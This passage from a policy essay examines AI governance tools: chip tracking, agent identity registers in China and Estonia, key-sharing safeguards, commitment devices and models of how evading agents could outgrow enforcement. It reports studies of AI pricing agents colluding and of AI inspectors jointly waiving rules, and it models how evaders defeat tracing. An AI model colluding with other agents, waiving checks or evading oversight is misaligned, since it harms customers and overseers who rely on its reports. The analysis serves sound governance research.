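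Fleet Intelligence is compatible with part of Reber's argument because it reports a chip's location rather than disabling the chip. But he also relied on the customer's consent, and a neocloud outside the United States will now have to accept the tool if it wants to rent out Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia's public position on tracking has also been unclear. Its trade association wrote in March 2026 that the Act's tracking rules were "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could implement the rules, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

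A company's denial cannot settle the matter, because Chinese inspectors cannot prove that a finished chip has no hidden function. Chinese buyers can choose other chips, though, and if enough did, the American list would cover a shrinking share of the world's compute. The June text allows for this risk: the Commerce Department would assess foreign competition every year and could waive the rules if they put too great a burden on American firms. If the world had two chip industries, each tracked by its own government, one power would find it harder to dominate, but the world's compute would also be harder to account for.

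### China's two half-registers

A register of agents raises the question of power more directly than a list of chips, because it concerns people. China has built a national system meant to hide the owners of agents from the businesses those agents deal with. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. The first author works for Red Date, a Hong Kong technology company, and the other three work for state bodies with roles in the system.

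They call the method *split-knowledge binding*. For an individual, it works as follows:

1. The owner proves her identity, partly with a face scan, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry gives the State Information Center, a body under China's economic planning agency, a reference number for her but not her name.
2. The center gives her a digital identity and links it to her agent's public key.
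3. When the agent contacts a service that requires credentials, it presents a fresh proof that a verified person is behind it. The service keeps the proof but does not learn who the person is.
4. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority orders the center to hand over the reference number for that agent. It then orders the ministry to match the number to a name.

The ministry knows the owner's name and the center knows the agent, but neither knows both. A thief who copied one database, or a corrupt employee with access to it, could not identify an agent's owner. Nor could a shop or social network, even if it wanted to sell the information.

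The center can still assemble a profile of what a person has registered without knowing her name, because all of her agents share a reference number. When a helper agent uses its parent's key, investigators can trace an action to the group but not to the copy responsible. Registration is voluntary for now, but owners will feel more pressure to register as more services demand the credential.

He and colleagues acknowledge the main limit, which is that the separation rests on law and organisation, not mathematics. A state that compels both bodies can therefore identify anyone in the register. They argue that the split at least makes such identification visible, because it leaves a record in two agencies. That record restrains the government only if a court, a journalist or an opposition party can see and act on it. The Ministry of Public Security also runs China's police, so a police investigator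 might need an answer from only one body outside the ministry.

He and colleagues propose a test for any country considering such a register. If companies are the greater threat to owners, hiding owners' names from companies protects them. If the state is the greater threat, people should hold their own credentials and decide what to reveal. Where courts do not effectively restrain the state, they conclude that a government should not deploy this kind of register. They apply the test to China but do not reach a verdict, which they treat as a legal question outside the paper's scope.

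They also argue that a country with strong courts should refuse tracing requests from a country without them, unless the requests meet its own legal standards. The market for agents would then split between these two groups of countries. No foreign court could refuse a tracing request under a singleton.

### Estonia's single register

Estonia's government has proposed a simpler system, in which an owner would register a code for an AI agent and a shared register would link the code to the owner, so that authorities could check whom the agent was acting for. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the government first intended to include companies and allow several agents per person, then narrowed the plan so that initially only individuals could register, with one agent each.

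Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism of the draft in October, calling it incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous if adopted as written. Arne Ansper, a development manager there, said that registering an agent would not make it secure. The agent would also need credentials as strong as an Estonian ID card for proving its identity and signing documents. If people gave broad authority to agents with weaker protection, the whole system could become less secure. By the deadline, only the State Chancellery had approved the draft, and none of the ministries had.

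These warnings concern theft and poor engineering, not tyranny. Judged by design alone, the Estonian register is easier for a government to abuse than the Chinese one, because it links the code and the person in one place. Estonians may still be safer from abuse if their courts and press can restrain officials. He et al. distinguish between a register's design, which determines how many bodies an investigator has to compel, and the country's institutions, which determine how hard it is to compel them. But institutions can change much faster than a register, and a later government would inherit all the links that earlier ones had collected.

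### Safeguards when one government holds every key

Building the tools with safeguards would be a third option in the payoff table. Suppose it is worth −1 with a singleton, 5.5 in a multipolar world and 9.5 under coordinated governance. Its largest regret is then 1, against 3 for building without safeguards and 2 for not building, so it would be the minimax choice. But the −1 is right only if the safeguards keep working after a tyrant has taken control. If they only make a takeover less likely, they reduce *x* but leave the singleton payoff at −3.

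An essay published by IFP proposes a three-year, $30 million programme to develop a small "guarantee processor" for AI chips. The processor would prove claims about how a chip was used without revealing the work, and independent researchers could check its published design for back doors. If American and Chinese engineers inspected such a design together, they would have a better basis for trust than Nvidia's assurances, though they would still need some way to confirm that the factory had followed the design.

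The same processor could enforce limits, such as a maximum size for training runs. It would accept updates, including new rules, and its case would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. A government with the authority to issue updates could block its opponents' work without a back door, by sending every chip a new rule, even though the published design would let everyone see how the rule would be enforced. Openness therefore protects people against a dishonest manufacturer or hidden foreign control, but does almost nothing against a government that controls the updates.

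**Several key-holders.** Cryptographers can divide a key into *n* shares so that using it requires at least *k* of them, in any combination. Unlike the Chinese arrangement, this makes an improper trace mathematically impossible unless enough holders take part. He et al. accept that this protects better against abuse, but object that managing the shares across a whole country would be difficult, that missing holders could block lawful requests, and that in practice the state would appoint the holders anyway.

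The table below illustrates the trade-off with five holders, assuming that each independently has a 20% chance of giving in to improper pressure and a 90% chance of being able to answer a lawful request.

| Shares needed | Abuse succeeds if all five are independent | Abuse succeeds if the government controls two | Abuse succeeds if it controls all five | Lawful request succeeds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
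| 3 | 5.8% | 48.8% | 100% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 100% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.8% | 100% | 59.0% |

Requiring more shares for an update helps a lot while some of the five holders are independent, even if the government has captured two, but it makes no difference once the government controls all five. Holders in other countries would be harder to capture. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each side could hold a share required for any update, so neither could change the rules alone. But a singleton could reach holders in any country.

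Holders who saw a takeover coming could destroy their shares of the key. If the system needs all five shares, one holder can make the key permanently unusable, but if it needs only three, three holders must destroy theirs. This would protect old records that only the shared key could open, as long as nobody had kept copies. The new ruler could still order everyone to register again.

**Devices that report but cannot disable.** A meter or network tap can send evidence to inspectors without any connection that could stop the chip. This matters most between countries. The draft treaty described earlier would let inspectors have chips powered off, but with a report-only device someone would have to do this on site, so a foreign official could not remotely shut down another country's hospital software. The device would have to lack any physical means of stopping the chip, because an update could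 otherwise add that ability later.

A government that controls the territory can use the reports to decide where to send police to cut the power. It would still need people to go to each site, and some of them might refuse. The risk of refusal constrains a ruler who depends on human officers, but it constrains a ruler with obedient machines very little.

This safeguard does little for a register of agents, because the harm comes from the report itself. Collecting less data and deleting it sooner would help more. In the Chinese design, services keep the proofs that agents present, for use in later legal action. If services deleted these proofs after a month, a new tyrant could learn much less about what people's agents had done before the takeover, but could still keep every proof from then on.

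Of these safeguards, only missing data and hardware would restrain a government that already controlled every key-holder. It couldn't recover records that nobody kept, or remotely disable a chip that has no circuit for it. The protection would last until the government replaced the equipment, which could take five and a half to eight years, according to the estimate Ansari cites for new on-chip controls.

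## Do the tools hold up against threats and long-run selection?

In a world of many powers, no single government can control every key, but the tools can still do harm. A company or state that can use them to prove it will keep a promise can often use them to prove it will carry out a threat. Over time, the AI agents best at avoiding the tools may multiply until the tools no longer matter.

### One program, a trade and a ransom

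*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) argued that people can gain power over an opponent by limiting their own choices. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. He makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept it.

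Promises depend on the same ability. The legal "right" to be sued helps companies borrow, because few people would lend to a company they couldn't sue. A kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner may not dare to, because the prisoner can't make a believable promise to stay silent. Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves.

Verification could let AI agents make something close to a binding commitment. Chan and colleagues recommend commitment devices for agents, such as escrow, in which a third party holds a payment until both sides have done their part. A program on a secure computer could play the same role. Suppose it holds the only copy of a decryption key. If $60,000 arrives before noon, the program sends the key to the payer. Otherwise, it deletes the key. Anyone can check what the program does and that its owner cannot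 change it.

In a trade, the key opens a dataset worth $100,000 to a buyer. She might fear that the seller would take her money and send nothing, but with the proof she pays and gains $40,000.

Now a hacker encrypts files worth $100,000 to a company and puts the key in the same program. Without the proof, the company might refuse to pay $60,000. It may think he is only 50% likely to restore the files, which makes paying worth at most $50,000. It may also expect him to accept less tomorrow, since deleting the key would earn him nothing. The program removes both doubts, so the company pays. It makes the same calculation as the buyer, but she could have refused without losing anything, while the company ends up $60,000 worse off than before the attack.

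*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it can also make threats credible, and gives ransomware as an example. The extent of the danger depends on how agents would prove their intentions. Leskelä describes six main approaches in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*.

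| Approach | Why others would believe the commitment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Agents can examine each other's code or reasoning | Trained AI systems may be as hard to read as brains |
| Central arbitrator | A far more capable system, which the agents build together, judges their honesty | It may cost more than the extra trade is worth |
| Trust networks | Agents that already trust each other vouch for others | Some links of trust must exist first |
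| Automatic devices | A simple mechanism responds to a trigger | It cannot handle complex agreements or surprises |
| Delegation | An agent with different incentives bargains for its owner | The delegate may be as hard to read as the owner |
| Repetition and punishment | Cheats lose later business or pay a penalty | An agent may behave well only until the stakes are high |

Leskelä expects agents to find it easier to prove cooperative intentions than to extort. Most of these methods need some help from the other side, and the target of a threat can refuse to give it. The exception is simple automatic devices, which suit destructive threats. The ransom program is one such device, and the victim also wants to check it because it contains the promise to return the files.

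A potential victim can use commitment too. If a company proved in advance that it could not pay ransoms, a hacker would have no reason to attack it. But if he had already set up his program, or never looked at the proof, neither side could back down and the files would be lost. Two states that committed themselves to incompatible demands could do far more damage. The Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders could not give the order, and anyone trying to stop a mistaken launch would have had little chance. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests research on commitments that the parties can renegotiate. Renegotiation would make mistakes less dangerous, but, as Schelling pointed out, a visible loophole also makes a commitment less believable.

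*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for agents that can simulate one another. Simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also make agents worse off by enabling new threats. Researchers have identified some restrictions on commitments that are guaranteed not to harm any party, which may be a better starting point than allowing any commitment.

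Agent identity helps honest traders more than extortionists. A seller benefits from a public record of kept promises, while a hacker known for carrying out threats has to keep evading the police. Companies that rent out secure computers could therefore refuse to run commitment programs for customers they cannot identify. This would do little to stop a powerful state, which can threaten its neighbours under its own name.

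### Cooperation at someone else's expense

A cartel has much the same problem as a treaty. Each firm can gain by secretly undercutting the agreed price, so the cartel lasts only if the others can catch cheats and punish them. Courts generally refuse to enforce the agreement. If each firm's pricing agent could prove to the others that it was running the agreed program, the firms would not need a court, and their customers would pay the higher price.

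Competition law in many places tolerates *tacit collusion*, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that this tolerance is based on the assumption that such collusion is difficult and unstable, which may not be true of AI agents. In the experiments of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three agents that valued future profits raised prices by 36%, but four raised them by only 11% and five by 3%. Mixing language models with an older kind of learning algorithm prevented lasting collusion.

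High prices do not prove that anyone is enforcing a cartel. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared how its rival behaved in the two markets. Only one of nine prompted but untrained language-model agents punished the cut. They also trained a small model against a rival that cheated, and in four of nine training runs it learned to match price cuts closely enough to make cheating unprofitable. Most of these agents therefore lack a way to enforce a cartel, and verification could give them one.

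AI inspectors might also collude with each other. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy. Pairs that had started to waive the rule together continued after the researchers removed the incentive to do so. The collusion persisted through the agents' memory of their dealings, and part of that memory was often enough to sustain it. Police forces rotate officers partly to limit bribery, but rotating AI inspectors would also require keeping the old inspectors' records from the new ones.

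### Which mechanisms work for language models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of getting self-interested agents to cooperate. Six language models played four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but selfish play undermines cooperation. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped fund the work.

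The best-known of these games is the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The researchers added one of these mechanisms at a time:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and can see what happened in the last three rounds.
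- **Reputation:** Players change partners every round and see each new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** Players can let a third party choose for them, under a plan that everyone can read in advance.
- **Contracting:** Players agree on payments to each other that depend on what each of them does.

For example, a contract might make a lone defector give the other player 2 points. Cooperating would then earn 2 points and defecting 1, whatever the other player did, so even a completely selfish player would cooperate.

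In the table, 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after 1,000 steps of simulated selection, in which the models that scored best became more common.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not measured |
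| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracting | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracting, selection made cooperation almost universal. This suggests that competition can favour cooperative agents if the rules reward them, which is encouraging for anyone worried by Bostrom's and Hanson's forecasts.

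However, the game software enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's plan. A company or state would need someone to collect the payment from a defector. The simulated selection also chose among only six existing models, all from 2025 or earlier and none designed to break the rules. The scores count only the players' own gains, so a successful cartel could score 1 while its customers suffered. Tewolde says in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the team is now studying whether the mechanisms also make harmful collusion easier.

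The weak results for reputation matter for agent identity because identifiers would let strangers look up an agent's past behaviour. In these games, the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, and more information made the results worse. Tewolde warns that other designs might do better, such as ones where agents first agree on how to interpret each other's records. Until someone shows this, identifiers look more useful for enforcing contracts than for helping agents decide whom to trust.

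### How quickly evaders could take over

A simple model shows what the tools would have to achieve over the long run. Suppose 1% of agents know how to evade the tools, and their number grows 10% faster in each generation than the number of honest agents. A generation here is one round of copying and revising agents. If *p* is the evaders' starting share, *s* their growth advantage and *d* the fraction of them that enforcers remove each generation, evaders make up half of all agents after

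*T* = ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / ln((1 + *s*)(1 − *d*))

generations, provided that (1 + *s*)(1 − *d*) is more than 1. With no enforcement, that is ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 generations. If owners revised their agents every three months, it would take 12 years, and if they did so every week, less than one.

| Evaders that enforcers remove each generation | Result |
|---:|---|
| 0% | Half of all agents after 48 generations |
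| 5% | Half after 104 generations |
| 8% | Half after 385 generations |
| 9.1% | The share stays at 1% |
| 12% | The share halves about every 21 generations |

Removing one evader in eleven, or about 9%, cancels out growth of 10%. Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect, but if it falls slightly below that rate, it only delays the outcome.

Removing honest agents by mistake makes the task harder. If enforcers remove 1% of honest agents each generation, they have to remove 10% of evaders to keep the evaders' share steady. In a population of a million, they would remove 1,000 evaders and 9,900 honest agents in the first generation, and the owners of the honest agents might well demand an end to the system.

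Evaders will also learn. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes how competing agents can keep forcing each other to develop new abilities. In one experiment, AI agents discovered sophisticated uses of tools by playing a simple game of hide-and-seek. Suppose enforcers begin by removing 20% of evaders, more than twice the rate needed to stop their share from growing, but each generation of evaders reduces that rate by a tenth. After eight generations, the rate is down to 8.6% and the evaders' share starts to rise. They reach half of all agents after about 70 generations, only 22 generations later than without enforcement. To keep evaders down, engineers would have to restore the original rate at least every eight generations, much as legislators have to keep lowering compute thresholds.

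Somebody also has to act on what the tools find. If enforcers shut down only half the evaders they identify, they need to identify 18% each generation to remove the required 9%. The tracing method of Chocron and colleagues traced about 19% of conversations when the operator rewrote every signal he could spot. If victims reported half of the evading agents, vendors who shut down every agent they traced would remove 9.6%, barely enough.

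A single safe haven can undo most of the benefit of removing evaders elsewhere. Suppose half of the evaders operate from a country that removes none of them, while every other country removes all of its own. The evaders in the haven would grow to half of the world's agents in about 55 generations, only seven later than if no country removed any. If the haven held only a tenth of the evaders, it would take 72 generations.

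Other countries could refuse to do business with the haven's agents instead of trying to shut them down. If losing access to banks and markets reduced the evaders' growth by more than about 9% a generation, evasion would no longer be an advantage. The contract in the prisoner's dilemma similarly removes the gain from defection. But banks would have to identify the haven's agents, and some firms would be tempted to keep trading with them secretly.

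The model assumes that the evaders' advantage stays constant, but it may change. Evaders who live by cheating honest agents would find fewer victims as evaders became more common. Those who only avoid the burden of compliance would keep their advantage, and could still be numerous enough to make the tools useless.

### When enforcement lasts too long

An enforcer that can keep evaders rare can also keep reformers rare. Suppose a government forbids AI agents to help people organise against it, but 1% of agents do so anyway and, if left alone, would multiply 10% faster than the rest. Removing 9% of the disobedient agents each generation would keep their share at 1%.

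Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI could perfectly preserve a detailed description of a wide variety of values. They also think institutions run by AGI could, with high probability, pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Digital storage makes the claim about preservation easier to believe. Suppose a government keeps nine copies of its rules, each with an independent 1% chance of damage in a year, and every year restores them all to whatever most copies contain. This fails only if at least five copies are damaged in the same year, which has about a one in 80 million chance of happening.

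Running an institution for that long is much harder, because it would have to keep finding and defeating new forms of resistance. Today's tools could not do this unattended. AGI might be able to renew them without relying on people who could change their minds, retire or rebel. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this century could be the most important in history, listed lock-in among the weak points of his case and, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". But a bad rule can do enormous harm in far less than a million years.

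Review dates are one possible protection. A treaty might require its members to vote on each rule every ten years. If a bad rule had a 10% chance of repeal at each review, it would have only a 12% chance of surviving for 200 years. But a good rule with the same chance of repeal would be equally unlikely to last, so reviews help only if members are more likely to repeal bad rules than good ones.

The default when members cannot agree also matters. If a rule continues until a majority repeals it, a determined minority may be able to preserve it by blocking reform. If it lapses unless every member renews it, one state can threaten to let it expire unless the others make concessions, and the commitment devices Schelling described would make that threat more believable. Requiring most but not all members to agree to renewal would reduce both dangers.

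Engineers could build an expiry date into the monitoring equipment. Equipment that nobody can update will expire on time, but evaders may make it useless long before then. If an authority can update the equipment to catch new evaders, it may also be able to change the date. Splitting the updating key among the members would make that harder, but someone outside the authority would still have to check that expired equipment had stopped reporting.

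Rights of exit provide a different protection, because a state that dislikes the rules can leave and show others how it manages without them. But they also create safe havens for evaders. A treaty could require a departing state to accept inspections for a few years, to give the others time to respond if it started a dangerous project. The state might still refuse once it had left, and the others would have to decide whether to force it to comply.

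A singleton has no rival states that could protect a country's right to leave. Bostrom suggests a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself to guard against its own failures. People could then move between them and compare how they were run. The singleton could still abolish that variety later, so its citizens would need courts, elections or some other internal check strong enough to stop it.
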